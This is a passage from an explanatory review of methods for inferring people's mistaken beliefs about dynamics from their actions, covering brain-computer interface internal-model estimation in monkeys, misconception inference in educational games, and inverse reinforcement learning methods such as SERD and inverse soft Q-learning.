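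Mismatch could also explain why BCI users have long struggled to hold a cursor still and to move it fast. The cursor usually went slower than intended when a monkey's estimated intended speed was high, and faster than intended when it was low. This comparison alone isn't convincing, because when moments are chosen for an extreme value of one noisy quantity, related quantities tend to be less extreme. Comparing by stage of the trial avoids that problem. While the monkeys were waiting at the centre, they intended to move the cursor less than it moved, and halfway to the target they intended to move it faster than it moved. In one recorded moment, units that pushed the cursor the same way according to the internal model pushed partly against each other in the decoder. The second row of the table gives a small example, where an intended 30 mm/s becomes 10 mm/s.

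### Could the fit be an artefact?

For an average session with monkey A, the believed rule has 58 free numbers, 52 of them in B̃, so a good fit alone is weak evidence for the model. Golub and colleagues therefore set aside one trial to each target, fitted the model to the rest, and then calculated the monkey's predictions on the trials they had set aside, without using the target positions. They repeated this until they had tested the model on every trial, and the 65% comes from these tests.

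They also rearranged the neural activity over time in a way that kept every cursor movement the same but scrambled the rest of the activity. Models fitted to the scrambled data had errors as large as the cursor's or larger. The same happened when they fitted the method to the cursor's velocity instead of the neural activity. Velocity provides only two numbers per step, so the method can do little more than rotate and rescale the cursor's movements to estimate what the monkey intended. To find the mismatch, the researchers needed a record of the monkey's action (the whole neural pattern) separate from its effect on the screen.

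Neither control deals with the monkey that can't keep unit 2 quiet. Neurons share noise, and a suitable set of weights can cancel some of it. A reviewer for the journal *eLife* asked whether the fitted model might cancel noise better than the decoder. In reply, Golub and colleagues simulated monkeys whose internal model matched the decoder exactly. They took an ideal neural pattern for each of 32 directions and added noise drawn from the recordings. The simulated commands had larger errors through the fitted model than through the decoder, while the real commands had smaller errors through the fitted model.

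The simulation probably understates the noise that sends a cursor the wrong way, which is the kind the reviewer asked about. To find the ideal pattern for a direction, the researchers averaged all the recorded patterns that had driven the cursor that way, wherever the target was. If noise had knocked the cursor 30° off course, the simulation would therefore treat the resulting direction as the one the monkey wanted.

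The reviewers also asked why the fitted model should count as a belief, since it might just be the decoder that calibration should have found. Golub and colleagues agreed that using it as the decoder might improve control, but left that experiment for later. Even if control did improve, the question would remain open, because weights that cancel noise would improve control whatever the monkey believed.

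### Changing the decoder in mid-session

An internal model should change when the device does. In 36 sessions with monkey A, the researchers let the monkey use the normal decoder for about 170 successful trials, then rotated the direction in which some or all units pushed and kept the new decoder for about 365 more. The rotation was 60° for half the units in 20 sessions, 30° for all the units in 11, and 90° for a quarter of the units in five. All but three sessions ended with a return to the original decoder. Throughout, the researchers re-estimated the internal model from the latest 48 trials.

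The estimated model moved gradually towards the new decoder, then back towards the old one after its return. As with the aftereffects in force-field experiments, the monkey's learning persisted after the conditions that produced it had ended. But the estimate never fully matched either decoder. It had been stable but wrong even before the change, which Golub and colleagues attributed to the monkey making few errors that could have corrected it.

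The shift confirms that the method can follow learning, but it doesn't identify what the monkey learned. Once the monkey steers better with the new decoder, its activity must fit that decoder better, whatever produced the improvement. In particular, the monkey might keep its old belief and aim to one side. Suppose the new decoder turns every push 30° anticlockwise, a rotation written R, and let d be the direction of the target. Leaving out the offsets, the two possibilities are:

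```
New belief, aiming at the target:      R·B_old·u = d
Old belief, aiming 30° clockwise:      B_old·u = R⁻¹·d
```

Turning both sides of the first line back by 30° gives the second, so exactly the same neural patterns satisfy both. Because the method assumes that the monkey aims at the target, it will always infer a new belief. But people who face a rotated cursor often aim to one side, so this is a realistic alternative explanation.

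The two accounts have different implications when only some units' pushes change, because aiming sideways alters the activity of all units together, whereas a revised belief could concern only the units whose pushes changed. Most of the 36 sessions changed only some units' pushes, but the published analysis of the internal model averaged over all the sessions.

*Neuronal Activity Distributed in Multiple Cortical Areas during Voluntary Control* also made that kind of comparison. Two monkeys controlled a cursor with only four units, each of which drove it in an arbitrarily assigned direction. Across eight such assignments, these units tended to shift their tuning towards their assigned directions. The other recorded units turned together, as re-aiming would predict, in only one of the eight. However, a uniform turn of the aim would not have helped much with such an arbitrary decoder. *Frontal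 and parietal planning signals encode adapted motor commands* has a closer setting, in which monkeys used a BCI with a rotated cursor. Signals from areas involved in planning already reflected the changed commands, which fits either a new aim or a plan made with a new internal model.

Re-aiming is a poorer explanation for the 65% found during ordinary control. If a monkey had consistently aimed to one side, its errors would have leaned that way, but on average they leaned neither way. Consistent re-aiming would also have appeared as a constant rotation when the researchers fitted the method to cursor velocity, but that fit explained none of the error. A monkey could still have used a more complicated strategy, such as a curved approach that differed from target to target. Golub and colleagues assumed straight aiming because the cursor's path was straight on average, and they suggested that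 other movement goals might explain even more of the error.

### Commands the brain can't easily produce

A monkey could also have the right belief but be unable to act on it. A reviewer asked whether some states of the motor cortex might be easier to reach than others. Golub and colleagues answered that the monkeys could move the cursor in practically every direction, with gaps between the directions typically under a quarter of a degree. This rules out a monkey that can only steer up, down, left and right, but it doesn't show that all directions were equally easy.

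Sadtler, Quick and colleagues showed in *Neural constraints on learning* (2014) that some decoders are much harder to learn than others. They recorded 85 to 91 units in each of two monkeys and found that the units' shared ups and downs followed about ten basic patterns. They called the set of possible combinations of these patterns the intrinsic manifold. They then switched the monkeys to new decoders, some of which responded to the usual patterns but assigned them to different cursor movements. Others required the units to vary together in new ways, outside the manifold.

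In the two-unit example, suppose that units 1 and 2 receive the same input and always fire the same number of spikes. The monkey can produce three spikes from each, or five from each, but not three from one and none from the other. The decoder subtracts one unit's count from the other's, so the cursor doesn't move, however well the monkey understands the decoder.

The experiment came out much like this. Over 42 sessions with decoders inside the manifold, the monkeys regained good control. They also did briefly worse when the original decoder was restored, a sign that they had learned something. Over 54 sessions with decoders outside the manifold, they improved little and showed no such aftereffect. Sadtler and colleagues had matched the two kinds of decoder for how badly they disrupted control at first and for how much individual units would have to change their tuning. But the monkeys had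 only 400 or 600 trials per session with the new decoder, so the result concerns learning within hours.

In one of the failed sessions, the monkey might have worked out that its old commands no longer worked but had no better ones available. Its activity would still suit the old decoder, so an observer using internal model estimation would conclude that the monkey still believed in that decoder. In the choice equations, the effort of producing an activity pattern belongs in the reward function R, not in the believed dynamics. Internal model estimation has no term for this effort, so any effect it has on the monkey's activity can end up in the estimated belief.

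Learning also has limits inside the manifold. In *Learning by neural reassociation* (2018), Golub, Sadtler and colleagues examined 48 experiments with three monkeys, using decoders chosen to be neither too easy nor too hard. The monkeys mostly kept their old patterns and used them for different targets. The best response would have been to move the cursor faster by producing new patterns suited to the new decoder, including stronger versions of familiar ones.

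In one session, the monkey needed 0.88 seconds to reach a target with the original decoder. When the decoder changed, the monkey's success rate fell from 100% to 18%, and successful movements took 3.73 seconds. At its best after learning, the monkey again succeeded every time but took 1.88 seconds. Across the experiments, the monkeys improved by steering the cursor more accurately, with hardly any increase in speed. The data showed only a slight trend towards new patterns.

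A monkey that is half as fast with a new decoder may be wrong about the decoder, or it may be making the best of the neural patterns it has. Galgali and Mante, in *Set in one's thoughts*, a commentary on the study, add that it may also lack motivation, because the monkeys might have produced new patterns if they had tried harder. As evidence against low motivation, they note that of all the ways to reassign the old patterns, the monkeys settled on those that steered most accurately. If they are right, a monkey can make nearly the best use of a new decoder and still look mistaken to an observer who assumes that every neural pattern is available to it. This may explain some of the mismatch remaining at the end of the 2015 perturbation sessions.

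### Later users and slower learning

These limits loosen over longer periods. Galgali and Mante thought that monkeys might add new patterns over days or weeks, and *Selective modulation of cortical population dynamics during neuroprosthetic skill learning* cites several studies in which skilled control required new cortical activity. *De Novo Brain-Computer Interfacing Deforms Manifold of Populational Neural Activity Patterns* (Iwama, Zhang and Ushiba, 2022) used scalp electrodes and found that the set of activity patterns changed shape as people learned an unfamiliar BCI. A computer model in *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* suggests that learning inside the manifold is quicker because it takes smaller changes to the connections between neurons.

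People can also improve a lot while the decoder stays much the same. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* describes T18, a man with tetraplegia who types by attempting finger movements. With practice, he went from 30–40 characters a minute to 110. The decoder kept the same architecture, and its daily recalibration only offset drift in the neural signals. The decoder's accuracy hardly changed, so his gain came mainly from attempting the movements faster. Able-bodied people also speed up when they practise a new movement, so T18 could have improved without revising his belief about the decoder.

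Internal model estimation would be harder for speech interfaces. A cursor task has a target on the screen at every moment, but when someone attempts to speak, nobody else knows exactly when each sound begins. Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026), in *From Neurons to Conversation*, also warn against treating the link between neural activity and intended speech as fixed, because users change their strategy in response to the decoder. The method would then have to infer both what the user was aiming for and what they believed.

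People, unlike monkeys, can report what they know about a device. *Stability of motor representations after paralysis* followed a participant, NS, whose BCI recognised which finger she was trying to move. She knew, at least anecdotally, which fingers the system tended to confuse. Over several weeks, her neural patterns for those fingers grew no more distinct. She received only delayed feedback after each attempt, whereas people in earlier studies who had continuous feedback did learn to adjust to changed decoders. Still, her neural activity alone would not have shown that she knew about the confusions.

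## 2012 to 2016: estimating rewards and believed dynamics together

A teacher watching a student play an educational game knows the goal because the game sets it, much as Golub and colleagues knew their monkeys' goal. A strange move is therefore a clue to what the student thinks the move will do. In *Inferring learners' knowledge from their actions*, Rafferty, LaMar and Griffiths (2015) developed a general method for automatically finding students' misunderstandings of what their actions do.

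### Choosing from a list of misconceptions

The method needs a list of candidate transition models, which can include common mistakes as well as the correct rules. For each candidate, the computer works out how a soft-optimal player who believed it would act. Bayes' rule then combines how common each belief is with how well it explains the student's actions:

```
P(model | actions)  ∝  P(model) · Π_t π(a_t | s_t, model)
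```

Suppose a spaceship has two buttons and has to move one step to the right. 80% of students think the red button moves it right and the blue one left, and the other 20% think the opposite. Students press the button they think is correct 90% of the time. If a student presses blue, the probability that they have the buttons reversed rises from 20% to 69%. If they press blue again without having seen the result of the first press, it rises to 95%. As in the fork example, the teacher can infer this only because they know the goal.

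Rafferty, LaMar and Griffiths ran an experiment with a similar spaceship for a short earlier paper, *Inferring learners' knowledge from observed actions* (2012). Twenty-five people learned what the buttons did by trying them, and could use a menu to record what they thought each button did. Each person also had to plan six whole flights in advance. In 73% of these flight plans, the method's best guess matched the person's stated beliefs about the buttons they used. When the button presses fitted several beliefs, the method tended to give those beliefs similar probabilities. In the 2015 article, which reports two laboratory experiments, the method was about as accurate as human observers.

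The experimenters had told participants that each button usually moved the ship in one direction or moved it at random, so the list of candidates probably included whatever a participant believed. Teachers can't count on this with real students, and a method that chooses from a list can't find a misconception that isn't on it.

Rafferty and colleagues also tried the method on a published game in which students play a microbe and buy mitochondria and chloroplasts to survive. They analysed the level that introduces sunlight. Each candidate model was a pair of numbers, one for mitochondria and one for chloroplasts, that a student might think ideal. Among 127 students from seven schools, the inferred beliefs significantly predicted scores on a later test. Students with moderate inferred numbers scored best, which makes sense because the game requires both structures but extra ones waste resources.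 This is weaker evidence than the spaceship experiment because nobody asked the students what they believed, and a student who bought twenty chloroplasts just to see what would happen would look the same as one who thought twenty was ideal.

### Learning from someone who knows the environment

An observer can also use a person's actions to learn about the world. *Apprenticeship Learning for Model Parameters of Partially Observable Environments* (Makino and Takeuchi, 2012) assumes that the person is an expert who knows exactly how the environment works. The expert's choices therefore contain information about the environment that the observer can't get from the environment's responses alone.

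One of their tests used a standard puzzle with two doors and a tiger behind one of them. The player gains 10 points for opening the safe door, loses 100 for opening the other, and loses 1 for listening, which indicates the correct side 85% of the time. From 100 steps of simulated expert play, the observer had to estimate the tiger's usual position, the reliability of the sounds from each side and the penalty for meeting the tiger. A program that then acted on these estimates earned an average reward of 1.04 or 1.09, depending on the estimation method, compared with 1.15 for the expert. Programs that had learned only from the environment's responses averaged −0.13 and −8.58.

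The penalty is part of the reward function, so this was already a small case of joint estimation. Makino and Takeuchi's methods estimated it at about −86 and −82 on average, starting from a prior guess of −50. The expert's caution alone could not have determined this number. Starting from even odds, someone who opens a door after one sound loses 6.5 points on average, while someone who waits for two matching sounds gains 6.7. But waiting also makes sense for a person who thinks the sounds are only 70% reliable and the penalty is only 30 points. For this person, opening after one sound loses 2 points on average and opening after two matching sounds gains 3.8. If the expert knows how reliable the sounds are, the recorded sounds and tiger positions can distinguish these explanations. If the expert might be wrong about that, these records are not enough, because they don't show how reliable the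 expert thought the sounds were.

Makino and Takeuchi also simulated a ticket-selling dialogue with 192 hidden states and 15 unknown parameters. As before, using the expert's choices gave significantly better results than using the environment's responses alone, but the program did not perform as well as the expert. They suspected approximate planning was the cause, because their method had to solve a new planning problem for every set of parameters it tried, with a 40-second limit for each. The method also had no gradient to show which way to change the parameters.

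### Three unknowns

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016) derives such a gradient for tasks in which the person can see the state. It also presents a more general version of the problem, in which the observer has only a record of states and actions and must estimate the reward R, the believed dynamics T_bel and the true dynamics T. Herman and colleagues called their approach Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics (SERD).

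The reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the brightness of a place on a map. T_bel and T each have their own parameters. SERD looks for the parameters that make the record most probable, and the logarithm of that probability has two main parts:

```
log P(record) =  Σ_t log π(a_t | s_t)           depends on R and T_bel
               + Σ_t log T(s_t+1 | s_t, a_t)    depends on T
               + a constant for the starting states
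```

The first part is the action term and the second is the transition term. To improve the fit, SERD changes all the parameters a little in the direction that raises the total, then repeats. For the transition term, this direction follows directly from the chosen form of T. The action term is harder, because a small change in one belief can alter the value of many states. For any parameter θ, the soft-optimal choice rule gives:

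```
∂log π(a|s)/∂θ  =  ∂Q(s,a)/∂θ  −  Σ_a' π(a'|s) · ∂Q(s,a')/∂θ
```

So a change makes an action more likely only if it raises the value of that action by more than the average for the actions available. Herman and colleagues then differentiate Q itself:

```
∂Q(s,a)/∂θ  =  ∂R(s,a)/∂θ                                          (1)
             + γ Σ_s' [∂T_bel(s'|s,a)/∂θ] · V(s')                  (2)
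             + γ Σ_s' T_bel(s'|s,a) Σ_a' π(a'|s') · ∂Q(s',a')/∂θ   (3)
```

If θ is a reward weight, line 1 is the matching feature and line 2 is zero. If θ is a parameter of the believed dynamics, line 1 is zero and line 2 multiplies each change in the expected next state by the value of that state. Moving probability between two equally valuable next states therefore changes nothing, so we can't tell from the person's choices which of the two they expected. Line 3 adds the effects on everything the person might do later.

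### Solving for the gradient

The unknown gradient ∂Q/∂θ appears on both sides of the last equation. Since the equation is linear in this gradient, a computer can solve for it directly. The computer can also start from any guess, put the guess into line 3, and use the result as the next guess.

This iteration always converges. Suppose two guesses differ by at most d in any state and action. Line 3 averages the guesses using probabilities that add up to one, which can't increase the largest difference, and then multiplies by γ, so the new guesses differ by at most γd. This makes the step a contraction, which means it has only one fixed point and each pass brings the guess closer to it. The soft Bellman equation also defines a contraction, so the computer can find Q in the same way before it computes the gradient.

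With γ = 0.99, the value used in the experiments, it takes about 460 passes to guarantee that the error falls to 1% of its starting size. Herman and colleagues suggest starting each calculation from the previous solution, which should be close to the new one because the parameters have changed only slightly.

With N parameters, |S| states and |A| actions, the direct solution takes on the order of N·(|S||A|)³ operations, while one pass of the iteration takes on the order of N·(|S||A|)². On a 10 × 10 grid with five actions, that is 125 million operations per parameter for the direct solution and 250,000 for each pass, so the two methods take nearly the same number of operations at 460 passes. On a 100 × 100 grid, the iteration takes about a hundredth as many operations as the direct solution. With either method, SERD has to repeat the computation after every change to the parameters, and it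 needs a finite table of states. Reddy and colleagues call it intractable for continuous states.

### Finding a way through the forest

Herman and colleagues tested SERD on a satellite image divided into cells of forest and open terrain. A simulated expert could move in four directions or stay put. On open terrain, a move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise veered left or right. In the forest, it succeeded with probability 0.3. If we ignore drift, advancing one cell therefore took an average of about 1.25 attempts in the open and 3.3 in the forest. The reward was six times the brightness of the cell, plus six at the goal.

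The expert followed a soft-optimal policy based on the true dynamics. SERD had to estimate two reward weights and 45 transition parameters, one for each of five possible outcomes under nine combinations of action and terrain. The main baseline used the same choice rule but estimated the dynamics from smoothed counts of the recorded moves and never revised them. The other baseline, relative entropy IRL, did worse than the main one, probably because it doesn't fully account for random transitions.

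SERD predicted new demonstrations by the expert better than both. The advantage was statistically significant with more than three training demonstrations, and SERD's transition model was also closer to the true dynamics. Herman and colleagues then used the learned reward and dynamics to compute how the expert should act on a second satellite image. SERD again did better, significantly so at least with more than 12 demonstrations. New terrain is a harder test of a transition model because the best route may pass through places that the expert rarely visited before.

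SERD's advantage comes from treating the expert's choice of route as evidence about the dynamics. An expert who avoids the forest leaves few records of what happens there, so counting gives a poor estimate, but the detour suggests that moving through the forest is difficult. *Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics in Inverse Reinforcement Learning Problems* (Herman, 2020) gives the example of a household robot whose owner steers it around a carpet because the carpet slows it down. If the robot assumes it moves equally fast everywhere, it will conclude the owner wants it near the walls or windows.

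But the owner might just want to keep the carpet clean. The satellite experiment limited this kind of ambiguity by letting the reward depend only on brightness and the goal. Even there, if the forest was darker than the open terrain, a dislike of dark cells could explain some of the detours. Recorded moves in the forest and differences in brightness within each terrain would help separate the two explanations.

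A companion paper, *Simultaneous estimation of rewards and dynamics from noisy expert demonstrations* (2016), also estimates how randomly the expert acts. The simulated expert had reward weights of 6 and 6 and a randomness setting of 2. Weights of 3 and 3 with a setting of 1 would produce the same choice probabilities, so the method can distinguish the two only through its prior assumptions.

### When the expert may be wrong

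SERD's equations allow the person to have a false belief, but the simulated experts never had one. In both 2016 papers, Herman and colleagues assumed that the expert knew the true dynamics, and they gave T_bel and T the same parameters. They aimed to learn accurate models from fewer demonstrations, and the companion paper leaves experts with false beliefs to future work.

This assumption makes the problem much easier because it lets both kinds of evidence bear on the same parameters:

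| | What the actions inform | What the transitions inform |
|---|---|---|
| Believed and true dynamics share parameters | Reward and dynamics | Dynamics |
| They have separate parameters | Reward and believed dynamics | True dynamics only |

In an example from Herman's dissertation, an expert in state 1 can choose action a or b, and can't go back after reaching state 2. In three recorded choices, the expert always picks a, staying in state 1 once and moving to state 2 twice. The expert might prefer state 2 and expect a to be more likely than b to lead there, or prefer state 1 and expect a to be more likely than b to keep them there. Both explanations fit the record perfectly, although most people in an informal survey by Herman thought the expert preferred state 2.

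So assuming that the expert is right about b doesn't tell us which explanation is correct when nobody has seen what b does. But suppose separate tests show that b keeps a person in state 1 nine times out of ten. An expert who knew this and wanted to stay would choose b, so this expert must prefer state 2. If the expert could be mistaken about b, the tests rule out neither explanation.

With separate parameters, the result can also depend on where the calculation starts. SERD starts with dynamics counted from the recorded moves. At the fork with the swapped signposts, these counts would give left a 0.1 probability of leading to A, although the traveller believes it is 0.9. If the calculation starts from 0.1, with no preference between A and B, it can fit the traveller's 80% left turns only by moving towards a preference for B. Once the predicted share of left turns reaches 80%, the gradient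 is zero and the calculation stops with the wrong answer.

Herman's dissertation proposes adding a prior that penalises differences between T_bel and T. This is sensible when people's beliefs are nearly right, but it makes the inference worse at the fork. Every combination in the earlier table fits the choices equally well, so even a very weak version of this prior selects a belief of 0.1 and a preference for B, the combination in which the traveller makes no mistake.

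Herman also suggests assuming that the two models agree only in some parts of the task, which can help a lot. Suppose the observer knows that the traveller is right about a familiar fork, where left leads to A with probability 0.9. If the traveller goes left there 80% of the time, the reward difference is 1.73. At an unfamiliar fork leading to the same two places, the traveller goes left only 30% of the time. From the reward difference, the observer can infer that the traveller thinks left leads to A there with probability 0.26. If the observer also knows where the roads really go, they can help the traveller reach A more often than the traveller would alone. Herman and colleagues hoped that comparing believed and true dynamics would eventually make it possible to improve on an expert's own performance in this way.

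In 2018, Reddy and colleagues tested a version of SERD with free beliefs on simulated users. It did better than chance but much worse than first learning the beliefs from tasks with known goals. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends joint estimation to high-dimensional tasks. Some later methods, such as the one in *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning* (2024), still assume an expert who acts almost optimally under the true dynamics.

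## 2018: learning believed dynamics from tasks with known goals

An observer who can set some of the tasks can estimate a person's beliefs first and their rewards afterwards. The observer watches the person pursue known goals, works out what the person expects each action to do, and then uses that estimate to interpret behaviour whose goal is unknown. Inverse soft Q-learning, the method of Reddy and colleagues, builds on this idea. Rafferty and colleagues had to list the possible misconceptions in advance, but this method can adjust a belief continuously. In principle, the believed dynamics can also take any form, not only the linear rule that Golub and colleagues assumed for the cursor.

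*IQ-Learn* (2021) has a confusingly similar full name, "Inverse soft-Q Learning", but it learns a reward and a policy rather than the person's beliefs about the dynamics.

### Working from an outcome that never happened

Recorded moves reveal only the true dynamics. Suppose a person in the middle of a grid presses the up key because they think it will move them right, but it moves them up. The recorded example is "middle cell, up key, cell above". From a thousand such examples, a computer can learn what the key really does, but the cell on the right, where the person expected to land, never appears as an outcome.

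The known goal makes up for this missing outcome. If the target lies to the right, the key press makes sense for someone who expects the up key to bring them closer to it. Reddy and colleagues express this as a constrained optimisation problem:

```
Minimise    − Σ_i Σ_(s,a) log π_i(a|s)     over the recorded choices in each task i
subject to  δ_i(s,a) = 0                   for every task, state and action

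where       δ_i(s,a) = Q_i(s,a) − Σ_s' T_bel(s'|s,a) · [ R_i(s,a,s') + γ V_i(s') ]
```

Each training task i has its own known reward R_i. It also has its own Q_i and V_i, because a cell is worth more when the target is nearby. All the tasks share one T_bel. The first line maximizes the probability of the recorded actions. The soft Bellman error, δ, is the difference between the two sides of the soft Bellman equation. Requiring δ to be zero ensures that the Q values used to explain the choices are those a person with belief T_bel would compute. Without this requirement, the computer could fit the choices with arbitrary Q values and learn nothing about beliefs.

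### A requirement that becomes a penalty

Herman and colleagues solved the soft Bellman equation afresh after every change to the parameters, which takes too long in large tasks. Reddy and colleagues let the computer adjust the Q values and T_bel together, and charge it for any Bellman error that remains:

```
cost = − Σ_i Σ_(s,a) log π_i(a|s)  +  (ρ/2) Σ_i Σ_s Σ_a δ_i(s,a)²
```

The weight ρ matters when no belief can explain the choices. Suppose we know that the traveller at the fork values A 1.73 more than B, and we see them go left 95% of the time. Even someone certain that left leads to A would go left only 85% of the time. Under the strict constraint, the best fit assumes this certainty and predicts 85%. With the penalty, the Q values can violate the Bellman equation to match the choices. If ρ is 0.002, as in the first of the simulations, and we have recorded 100 trips, the fitted Q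 values predict 95% almost exactly. Only the leftover Bellman error shows that something other than a belief about the road is affecting the choices.

A small Bellman error doesn't guarantee accurate values either. Rawat and Rust point out that adding a constant C to all the correct values produces an error of (1−γ)C. With γ = 0.99, values that are all too high by 10 produce an error of 0.1. A uniform shift like this doesn't affect choices, but less uniform mistakes can also produce an error that small.

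One conference reviewer of the paper by Reddy and colleagues called its penalty method simple but inefficient and unstable. Another thought it was optimistic to assume that the Bellman error could reach zero, and suggested presenting the two terms as separate costs.

*Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning* avoids the penalty by using hard constraints. Given a known reward, it requires the value of every action an expert took to be at least ε higher than that of every action they avoided, and the values of the actions they took to be within ε of each other. On a 25-cell grid, a standard solver found dynamics that met these constraints in about a second or less, while a version of SERD with known rewards took around two minutes. The method would need to be adapted for people with false beliefs.

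### Continuous states

When position and speed can take any value, the penalty can't cover every state. Reddy and colleagues instead let a random policy act in the real environment and apply the penalty only to a sample of the states and actions it encounters. A reviewer complained that they hadn't explained how to choose this policy, although it could strongly affect the sample.

The average over next states is also hard to compute, so they assume that the person expects exactly one next state after each action. The model therefore can't represent a person's doubt about what an action will do. A traveller who values A 1.73 more than B, but is only 60% sure that left leads to A, goes left 59% of the time. Under the assumption of certainty, the predicted rate is 85% if the traveller believes left leads to A and 15% if they believe it leads to B. The approximation suits tasks where people feel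 sure of what a control does, even if they are wrong.

### Why one training task is not enough

Reddy and colleagues warn that, with a single training task, the fitted model may always predict the best possible next state for that task. In a navigation task, this would mean the person expects to land on the target whatever they do. That belief makes every action equally good, so it explains only random choices. A slightly different belief, that only the keys the person tends to press lead to the target, can explain almost any behaviour.

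A second task can help distinguish between beliefs that explain the same action. Suppose a person in a row of cells has a red key and a blue key, and presses red to reach a target three cells to the right. They may expect red to move them one cell or all three. The experimenter then moves the target to the cell immediately to the right of the person's starting position. If the person expects red to move them one cell, they should still press it. If they expect red to move them three cells, it would overshoot the target by two. If they also expect blue to move them one cell left, they would need three presses in total whichever key they pressed first, so they would have no reason to start with red. Someone who reliably presses red for the near target therefore probably doesn't expect it to move them three cells.

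With more tasks, the person uses the same key to reach more targets, so the next state they expect from pressing it has to be a sensible step towards all of them.

Even a large number of tasks may not determine a person's believed dynamics if those beliefs are unrestricted. On a 7 × 7 grid with four actions, a full table of believed dynamics has 49 × 4 × 48 = 9,408 free numbers. A policy for one target cell has 49 × 3 = 147, so policies for all 49 targets provide at most 7,203. If the person is certain which cell an action leads to, that belief may still be identifiable, because when that cell is the target, no mixture of other cells is worth as much. Beliefs that spread probability over several cells are harder to recover.

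Knowing the rewards doesn't remove the problem when there are few observations, as *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning* found with intensive-care data. Clinicians had never given intravenous treatment to patients in one condition, yet the version of SERD with known rewards predicted a single next condition with complete certainty, which is medically implausible.

### Treating the error as a mix-up between actions

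Reddy and colleagues' other remedy restricts the belief itself. Their action-intent prior assumes that the person expects each action to do what some real action does:

```
T_bel(s'|s,a) = Σ_b T(s'|s,b) · f(b|s,a)
```

Here a is the action the person takes, and b is the one they would have taken if they had known the true dynamics. The computer now learns f instead of learning T_bel directly, where f is the probability that a person who takes action a in state s means to produce the effect of b. For the person who presses up expecting to move right, f gives b = right a probability of 1. On the 7 × 7 grid, T_bel has 9,408 free numbers, while f has 588, which is as many as the policies for four targets provide.

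The drawback is that the person can expect only outcomes that some real action could produce. With the swapped signposts at the fork, left really leads to A with probability 0.1 and right with probability 0.9. A mixture of these two distributions can represent the traveller who believes left leads to A with probability 0.9, but not one who is certain that it does. On the row of cells, the prior would rule out the belief in a three-cell jump unless some real key jumped three cells.

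The prior also makes the learned dynamics easier to use. Some IRL methods have no explicit transition model, so an observer can't replace it with the person's false one. With f, the observer can replace each recorded action with the intended one and run such a method on the corrected record.

### Simulated users

Reddy and colleagues first tested the method on a 7 × 7 grid in which a simulated user had to reach a target. Any cell could be the target, which gave 49 possible tasks. They scrambled the user's beliefs about the four direction keys. One user's confusion was the same everywhere, while another's varied from cell to cell, so that the left key might really move them down in one part of the grid and right in another. Both users acted almost optimally given their beliefs, and the computer received 1,000 demonstrations per training task.

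The estimated beliefs became more accurate with more training tasks. The uniform confusion was much easier to learn than the one that varied. The action-intent prior helped with the uniform confusion but had mixed effects with the varying one, even though the prior didn't exclude the second user's belief. In every cell, that user still expected each key to do what some real key does.

Scrambled keys are a fairly easy test. If scrambling only swaps the keys' effects, the user still believes they can reach the same neighbouring cells, so each cell has the same value under the false belief as under the true one. A reviewer asked whether it would be simpler to compute the best actions from the true dynamics and count which keys the user pressed instead. That should work here, but it fails when a false belief changes which route looks best.

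The second simulation used a belief of that kind. The user had to steer a point to a target inside a square with the arrow keys. Reddy and colleagues took the idea from research showing that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia. In one direction, the rule for position x, velocity v and key press u was:

```
x(next) = x + a1·v + b1·u
v(next) = a2·v + b2·u

Reality:        a1 = 1   b1 = 0   a2 = 1   b2 = 1
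User's belief:  a1 = 1   b1 = 1   a2 = 0   b2 = 0
```

Suppose the point is moving right at 0.05 per step and the user presses the left key, for which u is −0.01. The user expects the point to move 0.04 to the right and stop. It actually moves 0.05 and keeps going at 0.04 per step. As a result, the point swings back and forth around the target or leaves the square. No real key press could stop the point so suddenly, so the action-intent prior could not represent this belief.

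The computer started with a linear rule of the right form and had to find its eight numbers, four for each direction. It recovered the user's belief from demonstrations on 49 tasks, including the one kind of number the user had right. This supports sampling states and assuming a single expected outcome, at least for a user whose belief is certain and linear.

### From the belief to an unknown reward

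Once the observer has a belief, they can use it in a second stage:

```
Stage 1, goals known:    find T_bel from the choices, given R_1, R_2, … R_n
Stage 2, goal unknown:   find R from new choices, given T_bel
```

The second stage is ordinary IRL with T_bel in place of T. On the grid, the observer now has to find only 49 rewards, one per cell, and the policy provides 147 numbers. Reddy and colleagues also used the learned belief to infer which next state a person wants, so that a machine can help them reach it.

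To test the second stage, they returned to the user with the uniform confusion. They scored each method by the true reward collected by a policy that optimized the method's inferred rewards, using ten tasks and ten random seeds. Standard IRL, which assumed the user knew the true dynamics, could not recover the rewards, but the two-stage method learned accurate rewards from the same kind of misguided behaviour.

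One reviewer found this comparison unfair, because standard IRL assumes that the user isn't mistaken, and asked for a method that learned the belief and the reward together. The published paper includes such a method, the version of SERD with free beliefs. It beat a random policy but did much worse than the two-stage method.

This result supports collecting data on known tasks, but it doesn't show that the two-stage method makes better use of the same information, because that method had the advantage of training demonstrations with known rewards. The simulated users' beliefs were also badly wrong. The simulations don't show how well standard IRL would do if those beliefs were only slightly wrong, which the same reviewer asked about.

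### A false belief or the wrong key?

Another reviewer questioned whether users' errors with the scrambled keys reflected a false belief. Users see what each key does as they move through the grid. If they know the true effects, the reviewer argued, they might make errors only because they fail to choose the right key in time. A false belief would be more plausible if the experimenters had asked for one key press at a time without showing the result.

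The simulated users had a false belief, because Reddy and colleagues gave them a false transition rule to plan with. It is less clear whether a real person's errors would come from a false belief. A user who gives 1,000 demonstrations on each of 49 tasks makes 49,000 attempts, and hardly anyone would still believe after that many that the up key moved them right. But someone whose fingers keep landing on the wrong key might go on making the same error. The function f fits both people equally well, since it records only which action they took and which effect they wanted.

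The difference may not matter for inferring rewards, as long as the person makes the same mix-up in the new task. It does matter for fixing the problem, because explaining the keys would help a person with a false belief, while slowing the game down would help a person who fumbles. People who know they fumble might also keep away from the edge of the grid, which a person with a confident false belief has no reason to do.

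Reddy and colleagues assume that the person's belief doesn't change, and they consider this reasonable for someone who has practised with a robot but still finds it unintuitive. Their method also attributes every systematic error to that belief. One reviewer wanted a more principled way to combine a wrong belief with other departures from optimal behaviour.

### How well the training rewards must be known

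Telling someone what to do does not determine their reward function, because someone asked to reach a target may also care about speed, effort or looking competent. A reviewer asked how, in a real application, one would get a person to optimise a given reward as the soft-optimal model requires.

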